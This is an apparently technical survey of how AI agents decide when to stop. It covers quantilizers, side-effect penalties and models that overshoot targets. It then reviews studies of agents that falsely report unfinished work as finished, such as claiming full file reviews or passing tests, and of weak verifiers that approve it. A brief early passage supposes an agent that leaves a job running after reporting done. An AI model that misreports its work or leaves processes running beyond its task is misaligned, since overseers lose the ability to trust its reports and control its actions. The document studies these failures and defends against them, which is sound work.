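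A satisficer can also stop while something it started keeps running. Another commenter described a satisficer that builds a maximising helper to reach its target and leaves the helper running unsupervised. A coding agent could do something similar on a small scale by scheduling a job that retests the login every minute, then reporting that it has finished. The agent's done condition should require that every process it started has ended, except any the user asked to keep running.

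### Choosing from what a trusted person might do

A satisficer has no rule for choosing among options that are all good enough, and some of them may be terrible in ways its goal doesn't measure. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to choose in a 2016 paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. Taylor's agent, a quantilizer, starts from a distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as the actions people would take in its place, weighted by likelihood. It ranks the actions by how well it expects them to achieve its goal, keeps the top fraction $q$ (the top 1% if $q = 0.01$), and picks one of those at random.

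This limits the harm the agent can do, even if nobody has specified what counts as harm. Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the trusted distribution, and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Actions below the cutoff get a probability of zero. Those above it keep their relative proportions, but because they now have to fill the whole distribution instead of a fraction $q$ of it, each becomes $1/q$ times as likely. An action that straddles the cutoff gets less than that. For every action, therefore,

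$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}$$

Now let $h(a)$ be the harm that an action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $h(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,h(a)$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution, or 100 times for $q = 0.01$. Suppose one in 50,000 actions by trusted engineers causes $1,000 of damage, for an expected harm of 2 cents per action. Even if that action ranks highest, the quantilizer picks it at most once in 500 times, for an expected harm of $2, while a maximiser would pick it every time and cause $1,000 of damage each time.

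Taylor also proved that quantilizing has the highest expected score of any strategy with this guarantee. When each action's probability can be at most $\gamma(a)/q$, a strategy maximizes its expected score by giving the top-ranked actions their maximum probability first, as a quantilizer does.

#### What this does to stopping

A quantilizer has no stopping rule of its own, so when it stops depends on when the people in its trusted distribution stop. In a hypothetical set of records of 1,000 people filling a cauldron, 900 stop when it looks full, 95 check once more, 4 spend an hour checking, and one never stops checking. If more checking always makes a full cauldron more likely, the quantilizer ranks the person who never stops first.

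| Fraction kept | People in the pool | Chance of endless checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100% |

Nobody in the records diverts a river to the cauldron, so the quantilizer won't either. But lowering $q$ makes the rare bad habit more likely, in proportion to $1/q$, which is the most the bound allows, until the agent behaves like a maximiser. The same reasoning answers Armstrong's objection only in part. MIRI notes that a quantilizer can avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser, but only if its distribution makes that very improbable.

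How well a quantilizer works depends on the trusted distribution, and recordings of existing AI agents may be a poor source for it. In the repair runs that Cim and colleagues studied, up to 8% of the agents that reached a correct repair later broke it. If 8% of the base runs end with a broken repair, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ could end up to 80% of its runs the same way without violating the bound. Careful people would be a better source, but they are slower to record, and for tasks that no person has done there may be nothing to record.

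Applying the method at every step also weakens the guarantee. If an agent quantilizes ten successive choices with $q = 0.5$, a particular sequence could become up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as in the trusted distribution. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers do badly. An agent could instead quantilize once, over complete plans that include when to stop, but it would need a trusted distribution of such plans.

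The bound can also fail when the goal omits benefits as well as harms. Carey (2019) works out this condition in detail in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Suppose half the trusted engineers cut corners, at a hidden cost of $100, and the other half write useful notes, with a hidden benefit of $100, so the average hidden effect is zero. If cutting corners scores better on the visible goal, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ will copy only the corner-cutters and lose $100 each time.

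Carey also ran experiments on three simulated control and game tasks in which agents pursued a flawed score. On two of them, an agent trained to maximise the score found a way to never finish. One was supposed to drive a car over a hill to a finish line, but its score depended on how far right it was at each moment, so it stayed on the hill. The other trapped a pinball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. Quantilizers trained on recorded human play did better than the maximisers on all three tasks by the designer's intended measure.

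Quantilizers did not consistently beat simple imitation of the human players. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ was clearly better at making a simulated one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving and pinball. Of the three tasks, the theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The learned agents only approximated an ideal quantilizer, so these results don't refute the theory, but they suggest that the guarantee may have little practical value without a good way to learn the distribution.

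### Charging for side effects

Another approach penalizes the agent's score for changes to the world beyond what the task needs. Bostrom allows for this as an exception to the paperclip argument, and Soares lists "impact measures" as an open research problem. If the penalty for each spilled pail is equivalent to 50 cents, and another pail would add only 9 cents in expected value, the broom should stop. The penalty supplies $c$ without requiring the developer to list every possible harm.

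This penalty works less well against checks, such as recounting paperclips, that change almost nothing outside the computer. An agent with only this penalty could recount forever, so it would also need a penalty for using time or computing power.

The developer also has to choose a baseline for measuring the agent's effects. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, a broom could reduce its penalty by preventing changes it didn't cause, such as other people using the well. Using what would have happened if the broom had done nothing avoids this problem, but the agent then has to predict a world it will never observe.

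### Language models that overshoot

These arguments apply to agents that consistently maximise something, which present language-model agents don't do. For example, the research agent stopped before writing any experiment code, when almost any further action would have improved its chances of success. Codex's goal mode is closer to the broom's situation, because the agent has to treat completion as unproven. A maximiser that took this literally would never finish, but Codex stops once it is confident enough.

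Inconsistent agents can still keep acting after reaching a goal, however. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple tasks where more is not always better. Each model did ten 100-step trials of each task. In one task, the model had to keep a simulated bodily measure near a target by choosing how much to eat, while random changes pushed the measure up or down. After every step, the model saw the new level and a reward, which fell if the level was too far above or below the target. Both models largely succeeded at this task.

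With two such measures to control, both models often failed, usually after doing well for a while. In one trial, GPT-4o mini had let the second measure rise to about 300 above its target, so it should have consumed nothing for that measure. Instead it consumed 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, to 325 units at step 99, when the measure was 10,984 above target. In another trial, it reduced an excess from 48 to 31 over four steps, but then began consuming 5 units a step and finished 131 above target.

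In another task, the models could collect up to ten units per step, divided between two resources, and each additional unit of the same resource earned less reward. The best approach was to keep the totals roughly equal. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one trial by collecting both resources, but from step 11 it collected ten units of just one at every step and ended with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. Telling the models explicitly that balance was beneficial helped a lot, although GPT-4o mini still ended one of those trials with 125 units of one resource and 1,105 of the other.

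Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this behaviour to that of a runaway optimiser. The two look alike from the outside, but the cause must be different from the one in Bostrom's argument. The paperclip AI continues because continuing improves its expected score. These models kept eating while their reward fell, even though their goal gave them a reason to stop and a competent maximiser of that reward would have done so.

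Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may increasingly copy the pattern of its own recent actions and lose track of the original instructions. The steady increase of 5 units fits this explanation well, since language models are good at continuing a series of numbers. They also suggest that models may default to maximising when confused, perhaps because of how developers train them. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The models' context windows, which limit how much text they can process at once, were far from full, so a lack of space doesn't explain the behaviour. In a later abstract for *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose say they still don't know why the problem appears only with more than one objective.

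Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish examples of failures but no failure rates, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the experiments give little idea of how often current agents would fail this way. In some trials, the models succeeded to the end. Researchers at Anthropic use a scale of "error incoherence" that runs from 0, when a model makes the same error every time, to 1, when its errors are random. An ideal maximiser with the wrong goal would score 0, but models that overshoot in only some trials must score higher. One good test run is therefore weak evidence that such a model will stop next time.

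The remedy depends on the cause. Adding a penalty to the objective should stop a maximiser, but these models continued even though the reward they were shown fell at every step. A simple rule in the harness would probably work better for them, such as blocking further consumption for any measure already above its target.

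## How often agents say they have finished when they have not

An agent can also stop too early and report success, which gives the user no reason to check. Researchers measure this by comparing agents' reports with records of what the agents did, or with the files and databases they were supposed to change. Rates of false success reports range from about 6% of all runs in one study to 80% of incomplete runs in another. Much of that range comes from differences in the tasks and in the denominators.

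### File reviews that skip files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) presents OverclaimBench, a test made up of five reviewing tasks. Three involve code: auditing the security of a billing service, checking infrastructure settings, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. The other two are vetting a collection of mathematical proofs and planning a software team's next round of work. Each task has at least 100 files, and the agent has to write a one-page brief and say how it scoped the review. Nothing obstructs the work, and the files for each task fit within every model's context window.

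Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. That made 1,140 runs.

To find out which files an agent had read, the researchers listed the lines that appear in only one file. A file counted as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared in a tool's output. Opening the file or searching its contents could produce such a line, but listing its name could not. Reading by subagents, to which the main agent hands part of the work, also counted. The measure is generous, since one line of a long file is enough. A separate model then compared each final report with the list of untouched files and judged whether the report stated that every file had been read, disclosed the gap or didn't mention it.

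Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, so 80.4% of incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. All of Opus 5's misleading reports falsely claimed a complete review, whereas Grok-4.6 made that claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but didn't mention the gap in 65.9%.

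A user who sees only the report needs to know how often a claim of a full review is true. Agents touched every file in 366 runs. Even if all 366 reports claimed a full review, there were 409 false claims, so such a claim was more likely to be false than true on these tasks. Some of the true claims also described thin reviews, since agents read less than half of the lines in 17.8% of the runs where they touched every file.

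Each task also contained between one and four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Left files untouched and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and said so | 152 | 76.8% |

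Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. The misses came from unread lines rather than from the claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most, partly because many of them were reviewing proofs, where the defects were hard to spot. But their users at least knew that some material was unread.

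Leaving files unread can be reasonable. An engineer auditing a billing service might search for the code that handles card numbers and skip the rest, because another file is worth reading only if it could change the brief. OverclaimBench doesn't count selective reading as misleading if the agent discloses it. An agent that reads 60 of 100 files passes if it says so, but it would fail if it claimed to have read all 100, even if it had skipped only one.

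An agent can also misreport a file it has read. The researchers asked a model to sign off on one proof containing a faulty step. In some runs, the model restated the step correctly and approved the proof. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although only the faulty step lacked one. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the proof as written.

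In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. It also reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, out of 600 in each condition, and the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183, so users would be better off with subagents. However, reports were less likely to disclose the gaps that remained, and the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. One possible reason is that the main agent has no information about what its subagents skipped. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

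These rates describe demanding reviews and shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general. The researchers refined the tasks by testing them on Claude Opus. They chose large collections with evidence spread over several files because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims.

### Reports from real coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 code repositories, using logs that developers had published. A model picked out episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass discarded nearly half of these for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent reported its work inaccurately, for example by claiming that tests had passed when they hadn't.

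That figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure the share of sessions with a false report or the share of reports that were false. It misses developers who never noticed a false report or who fixed the code without complaining.

The share of complaints that were about self-reports rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but complaints of all kinds became less frequent per user message, so false reports didn't necessarily become more common. A shift toward command-line agents may also explain part of the rise. Self-reports were the subject of 26.66% of complaints about command-line agents and 20.36% of complaints about agents in code editors, and command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months. Within each kind of tool, the trend was upward but not statistically significant.

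Estimating how often reports are false requires a sample chosen without regard to complaints. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) drew 500 sessions at random from one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used. They took one report from each session where they could and compared 435 reports with the records that came before them. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported, and 57 of those reports contained three or more such claims.

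This figure is the closest thing here to a base rate for everyday coding, but it includes miscounts and mistaken explanations as well as false completion claims. The developers were early adopters who had agreed to publish their logs, and each session, whatever its length, contributed at most one report. The figure may be too low because claims that couldn't be settled from the record didn't count as unfaithful.

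Yang and colleagues used a second collection of 339 claims to see what kinds of claim go wrong. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Some claims fell into more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed its work to the wrong branch. |
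| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten. |
| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for silent playback without isolating the cause. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent called a new fix "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check on the previous version. |

These shares depend on what users notice. A user soon discovers that a feature doesn't work, but may never discover that the agent's explanation of an old fault was wrong.

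Many of the claims of success came with real edits and passing tests. In one case, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program the plugin had to work with. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user it should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it in the real program. The agent had confirmed an easier done condition than the one the user cared about. Resolving an admitted false claim took a median of three more user turns and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time, though some cases took far longer.

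Yang and colleagues also built a program called FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to check each claim in a report against the record, guided by the four categories. On 2,356 claims from the random sample, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The categories probably helped, although the comparison also changed other parts of the procedure. FaithDetector can be too strict. It flagged a report that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards, even though the command normally creates it. (The next section covers checks that run before anyone accepts the work.)

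### Agents that build other agents

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents written requests either to build an agent from an empty folder or to raise a working agent's score. The researchers compared 61 final reports with the coding agents' actions, their files and the feedback they had received. The coding agents claimed completion in 40 reports, and those records contradicted nine of these claims. The records contradicted none of the other 21 reports, in which the coding agents admitted partial completion or failure.

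In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both practice cases, but it had never run that version of the program. In another, one round after receiving feedback that no citations matched, Qwen3.6 reported that its research agent was validated and that every citation resolved.

Nine in 40 is a strict count, because a report was not counted as false just because the delivered agent later failed the hidden tests. Most of the delivered agents did badly on those tests. The 50 built from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100, and 20 of them scored zero. An audit against the record can therefore miss much unfinished work, because if an agent never runs the test that matters, the record may not contradict its claim.

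In a third group of tasks, builders added features to existing agents. The researchers then ran the modified agents and found that 13 of the 33 reported at least one outcome that their own logs or files contradicted. One reported that a change had been applied exactly once, but its log showed that the change had never been applied. Each modified agent handled six cases, so the rate per case may be much lower.

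### Failures, runs and claims

A study that covers only failed runs can make false reports of success seem more common than they are. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight families of models. A program checked whether each conversation had left the database in the right state, and 1,730 had not. In 616 of those, the agent's closing message claimed success, for example by saying that a refund had gone through. That is 36% of the failures but only 6% of all conversations.

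If every successful agent also said it had succeeded, about 7% of the success claims in the customer-service conversations were false, compared with more than half of the claims of a full review in OverclaimBench. Most of the difference arises because agents succeeded in 82% of the customer-service conversations but touched every file in only 32% of the reviews.

Other high figures also count only failed runs. Advani found false claims of success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs by older models on tasks involving personal apps, leaving out runs that gave no verdict. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents controlling robots, Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%. Multiplying these figures by the agent's failure rate gives an estimate of how often a user will receive a false report. An agent that claims success in 80% of its failures but fails only 5%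 of the time gives a false report in 4% of runs, compared with 20% for an agent that claims success in 40% of its failures but fails half the time.

### Why agents report unfinished work as finished

Of the proposed explanations, the effect of training has the most direct evidence, though that evidence comes from different models than the ones in these studies. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls the behaviour "apparent-success-seeking". On large tasks that were hard to check, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often skipped the harder parts, then listed everything they had done in a way that implied the work was complete. When asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, the agent typically admitted at once that it hadn't. The researcher also tried a harness that let the agent exit only after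 it stated that it had completed the task and a checklist. The agent sometimes made this statement when it was false.

The essay speculates that training rewarded agents for skipping the parts of a task where they might visibly fail, and for not mentioning that they had skipped them. Suppose a grader gives 100 points for a report of a full review and 50 for an honest report of half a review. It gives nothing for a false claim that it catches, but it checks the record only one time in ten. A false claim then earns 90 points on average. Training with this grader would favour lying over admitting the gap, and over finishing the review whenever the agent's extra work reduced its reward by more than 10 points.

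There is some evidence that real training has had this effect. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. Yang and colleagues cite a model trained to simulate software environments, which learned to add assurances of success to its output. These raised its scores from a judge without making the simulation more accurate. Neither case shows that the same thing happened to the agents in OverclaimBench, since nobody varied how those models were trained. The Redwood essay describes one person's experience with unusually difficult tasks, and its explanation of the cause is openly speculative.

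Smyth and colleagues also suggest that a model could learn to make false claims of completion without ever being rewarded for one. If its training tasks were easy enough that it always did the work, its claims to have finished would always have been true. It could then have learned to make the claim whether or not it had done the work, and this would show only on longer tasks. A better grader would not help in that case, because the model would never have skipped any work during training for the grader to catch.

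Apparent-success-seeking doesn't explain every early stop. When asked to add features to existing agents, Qwen3.6 submitted nothing on any of the ten *AgentSWE* tasks. It typically ended its session just after announcing a plan, leaving nothing a grader could mistake for success.

#### Claims that cost less than work

Agents may falsely claim completion because writing that claim takes far fewer tokens than, for example, reading another hundred files. If so, they should make more false claims on harder tasks, but the evidence is mixed. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks. False claims were also difficult to produce with simpler collections of files, which also supports this prediction. But Advani found higher rates of false success on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after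 little exploration. In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, even though the first group avoided far more work.

Agents may also make fewer false claims when someone can contradict them. In Advani's data, false success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the phone-company tasks, where the simulated customer could check the phone. The tasks also differed in other ways. A customer who replies that the phone still doesn't work gives the agent information, so the result could occur even if agents don't tend to exploit a lack of checking.

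#### Losing track

On a long run, an agent may report the wrong thing by mistake. One builder in *AgentSWE*, running on GPT-5.5, described improvements that were in a later, lower-scoring version of its program and not in the one it delivered. This looks more like confusion between versions than an attempt to impress. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.30% of all complaints to lost context, but they couldn't determine a cause for nearly half of the inaccurate self-reports, so lost context could account for considerably more.

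In many cases, the agent had the evidence it needed to see that the task was unfinished. The agents in the Redwood essay usually gave the right answer when asked, although the question may have prompted them to look again. In *RUIBench*, a fresh model that saw only the final images the agent had already received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Missing evidence therefore can't explain most of these claims, but the result doesn't show whether the agent misread the images or never consulted them. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) makes a similar point about agents in simulated rooms, where an observer can't tell whether an agent misjudged the situation or used the final report as a default way out.

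#### Running out of room

Agents may also stop early because they are near the limit of their context window or wrongly estimate that they are, which researchers call "context anxiety". The Redwood essay reports that Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context. An agent could learn to do this if running out of context during training usually meant failing. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test built from scientists' requests, 47.4% of the runs that ended normally succeeded according to a majority of judges, compared with none of the 224 runs that hit the context limit.

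Anthropic saw the problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was strong enough that summarising the earlier conversation to free up space did not fix it, and the engineers had to restart the agent with an empty context and a set of handover notes. This is a developer's report and gives no rates. The available measurements are of related behaviour. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) found that Claude Opus first chose to condense its context at a median of 16% of a 128,000-token budget when it was not told to wait until the context was 85% full. *Lost in Context* (2026) found that when a model's reasoning on a puzzle expressed worry about how much room was left, the reasoning was shorter and the answer was more often wrong. This is a correlation, so the worry may not have caused the errors.

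Running out of context space probably did not cause most of the false claims in OverclaimBench. The files for four of the five tasks would have filled at most 27% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models. A model could still stop long before it needs to if it misjudges how much space it has left, as Claude Opus seems to when it condenses its context so early.

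## Checking the work before accepting that it is done

If a harness ends the run whenever the agent says it has finished, the agent approves its own proposal to stop. A designer can instead have a verifier judge whether the done condition holds when the agent proposes to stop. The run ends only if the condition holds. Otherwise, the harness gives the agent the verifier's reasons and the agent continues.

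A verifier can be a test, a program, a model or a person, and it can make two kinds of error. It can approve wrong work (a false pass), which ends the run with the fault still there, or refuse correct work (a false rejection), which usually leads to another round.

| Who gives permission | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Almost nothing | Whatever misled the agent during the work also misleads its verdict |
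| A checklist the agent fills in | A few more tokens | It helps with forgotten items, but the agent can tick one it never did |
| A second model as critic | Another model run, sometimes a long one | It approves plausible work without looking closely |
| Executable tests | Computer time, plus the effort of writing them | They pass faults that no test exercises |
| A deterministic gate, which applies fixed rules to recorded evidence | Little per run, but somebody has to write the rules | It misses any requirement the rules leave out |
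| A person | Paid time and a wait | They approve too quickly, especially if they trust the agent |

Having a second model check the work is a weaker safeguard than it seems. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used operating-system permissions to keep three agents in separate roles. One read the full requirements and planned, one edited the code, and one gave the verdict. The verifiers approved 49.4% of the submissions that a grading program rejected, but refused fewer than 19% of those it passed. Including the many runs in which the verifier never gave a verdict lowers the first figure to 22.3%. Some verifiers approved without opening the evidence, and others repeated the coding agent's claim that it had finished.

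A critic does better when it examines the result for itself. For agents that operate phones and computers, *VeriCUA* (2026) presents a verifier that explores the application before deciding. On a set of Android tasks, it wrongly passed 7.7% of failed runs, compared with 15.4% for an ordinary model judge. It gave no verdict on 18% of runs because its findings were inconclusive.

People make these mistakes too. In a 40-session study by Kim and colleagues, people paired with agents often ended up approving quickly. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 apparently successful runs from a human-labeled benchmark and judged that 8 had failed.

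### Evidence-carrying termination

Liu's gate, mentioned in the opening section, is a detailed example of a deterministic gate. Suppose a user asks how many logins failed at the Paris office in March and which day had the most failures. The gate uses three documents.

- The task contract lists what a finished answer must contain. Here that is a number and a date, both about Paris and both covering March. It also says which calculations the agent may use, such as a sum or a maximum, and how many pieces of evidence each answer needs. The agent can't write or change the contract during the run.
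- The ledger is the record of evidence. Each tool call leaves a receipt that identifies the call, the data it returned, whether it succeeded, and which office and dates it covered.
- The certificate is the agent's proposal to stop. For each answer, it gives the value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that produced it, for example "412 failed logins, from receipts 3 and 7, by addition".

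A program then checks the certificate in a fixed order:

1. It confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger, using digests (short codes that change if the underlying text changes).
2. It looks for missing answers, forbidden extras and conflicting receipts.
3. It confirms that every cited receipt exists and records a successful, validated call.
4. It compares each receipt's office and dates with the contract.
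5. It confirms that the contract allows the calculation.
6. It repeats the calculation and compares the result with the agent's figure.

If any step fails, the program returns "continue" with a reason. It does the same if it crashes, so a fault in the gate can't end a run as a success.

#### What the gate caught

Liu built 48 tasks from eight invented data sets, with six kinds of question in each, such as looking up a value, adding values or recognising that data are missing. Two independent programs had to agree on every answer. Liu then made nine versions of each task, one sound and eight with a planted fault:

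| Planted fault | What it would look like in the Paris example |
|---|---|
| False completion | The agent signals that it has finished but gives no answers |
| Irrelevant evidence | It cites a receipt about the London office |
| Hidden error | The server replied normally, but the reply contains an error message |
| Wrong scope | The evidence covers February |
| Partial answer | The date is missing |
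| Altered value | The receipts add up to 412, but the answer says 421 |
| Forged reference | It cites a receipt that isn't in the ledger |
| Stagnation | It repeats a useless call when another would work |

Liu used 12 tasks for development and the other 36 for the test, which gave 288 faulty versions and 36 sound ones.

| What gave permission | Faulty versions approved (of 288) | Sound versions refused (of 36) |
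|---|---|---|
| The agent's completion signal | 252 | 0 |
| The agent's check of its own work | 252 | 0 |
| An existing termination critic | 252 | 0 |
| A model critic that saw the full record | 56 | 18 |
| A checker that knew the correct answer | 144 | 0 |
| Liu's gate | 0 | 0 |

The existing critic was a weak baseline because it decided every case with permissive shortcuts and never called a model. The critic given the full record is a fairer comparison, and it rejected half of the sound work. The checker given the correct answer probably approved so many faulty versions because some faults damage the evidence but leave the answer correct.

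In a follow-up, a model worked on new tasks under four of these arrangements. From 66 unfinished starting points, the gate never let the model stop without support. The existing critic, now with its usual recovery procedure, let it stop without support 40 times, and the critic with the full record 18 times. Including sound starting points, 97 of 132 runs under the gate ended with a supported answer, compared with 92 under the existing critic and 64 under the critic with the full record. The gate used about 4,650 more tokens per run than the existing critic, at an extra cost of a quarter of a cent.

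#### What the gate cannot check

The perfect score is partly due to the test's design, since Liu chose faults that match the gate's rules. When Liu removed the rule about missing answers, all 36 partial answers passed the gate. As with Anthropic's feature list, the gate would not check a requirement that nobody wrote down.

The gate also relies on the software that writes the ledger being trustworthy, because digests reveal a changed record but not one that was false from the start. The gate can repeat a sum or a ranking, but it can't check whether an explanation makes sense. An approval therefore means only that the recorded evidence supports the answer under the contract, not that the answer is true.

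### Retrying until a check passes

A harness that sends the agent back after every failed check will eventually accept something. How often the accepted work is wrong depends on both the agent and the check. Suppose the check passes 95% of correct repairs and 20% of wrong ones.

- If 30% of attempts are correct, 1,000 attempts include 300 correct ones, of which 285 pass, and 700 wrong ones, of which 140 pass. So 140 of the 425 accepted repairs, or 33%, are wrong.
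- If 5% are correct, 47.5 correct attempts and 190 wrong ones pass on average. Now 190 of 237.5, or 80%, are wrong.
- If the repair is impossible, every pass is false. Each attempt has an 80% chance of failing the check, so ten attempts all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The other 89% of the time, the agent gets a false pass within ten tries.

The check is the same in all three cases. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the chance of ending with a correct result after up to $N$ independent attempts:

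$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

Here $a$ is the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and $s$ is the chance that it passes, whether or not it is correct. In the first case these are 0.285 and 0.425. More attempts push the part in brackets towards 1, so the chance of success levels off at $a/s$, or 67%. Retrying makes it more likely that some attempt passes, but doesn't change the chance that a passing attempt is correct.

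In practice, a late pass is less likely to be correct than an early one, because the earlier failures are evidence that the task is hard. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are repairs it gets right on 30% of attempts and half are impossible. A repair that passes on the first try is correct 46% of the time, and one that passes on the tenth only 7%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this effect in coding models, and also found that with a penalty for false passes, further attempts soon did more harm than good. A harness should therefore record how many attempts failed before one passed and give that number to whoever relies on the result.

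These figures assume that each attempt is independent of the others. An agent that reads the reasons for a rejection may improve its next repair, or it may only learn what the check tests.

A check's error rates can also change when the agent's model changes. Iyengar compared 17 older models on one set of programming problems with fixed tests. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weakest model and 31% of those from GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. A team that upgrades its agent should measure its checks' error rates again.

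False rejections matter most when there is no second attempt. An agent fixed 32.5% of a set of real software faults with one try at each. When a model judge had to approve each fix first, this fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct fixes and nothing replaced them.

#### Requiring several checks

One remedy is to require several checks to pass. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect if the checks err independently. In the example, each extra check multiplies the odds that an accepted repair is wrong by 0.20/0.95, or about a fifth.

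| Checks that must all pass | Wrong results if 30% of attempts are correct | Average attempts | Wrong results if 5% are correct | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 2.4 | 80% | 4.2 |
| 2 | 9% | 3.3 | 46% | 12 |
| 3 | 2% | 3.8 | 15% | 20 |

On a long task, the agent can also check partway through. Zhao and colleagues studied an agent that checks its work every $k$ steps and, after a failure, goes back to the last point that passed. Checking more often adds work, but less work is lost when a step goes wrong. With a perfect check, the best interval is roughly $\sqrt{c/\varepsilon}$, where $c$ is the work a check takes, measured in steps, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance of an error at each step. They tested this with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where it made an error on about 5% of steps and a check took slightly less work than a step. The formula gives an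 interval of about four steps, and checking every four steps took the least work of the policies that met their reliability target. Only 1 of 100 chains failed under this policy, compared with about half of a separate set run without checks.

### Deciding how many checks to run

Always requiring three checks is wasteful when the first two fail. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a rule for deciding after each result whether to accept, reject or check again. An earlier section priced each test in dollars, but this rule requires only the error rates a designer will tolerate.

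The rule tracks the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better "the repair is correct" explains the results so far than "the repair is wrong":

$$\lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{correct})}{P(x_i \mid \text{wrong})}$$

where $x_i$ is the result of check $i$. With the same check as before, a pass multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, and a failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625. The ratio starts at 1.

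The designer chooses $\alpha$, the tolerated chance of accepting a wrong repair, and $\beta$, the tolerated chance of rejecting a correct one. *Wald’s Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a set of online course notes, gives the two boundaries:

$$\text{accept if } \lambda_n \ge \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{reject if } \lambda_n \le \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

For $\alpha$ = 1% and $\beta$ = 5%, the agent should accept at 95 or above, reject at about 0.05 or below, and otherwise check again. One run might go like this:

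| Check | Result | Likelihood ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 4.75 | Check again |
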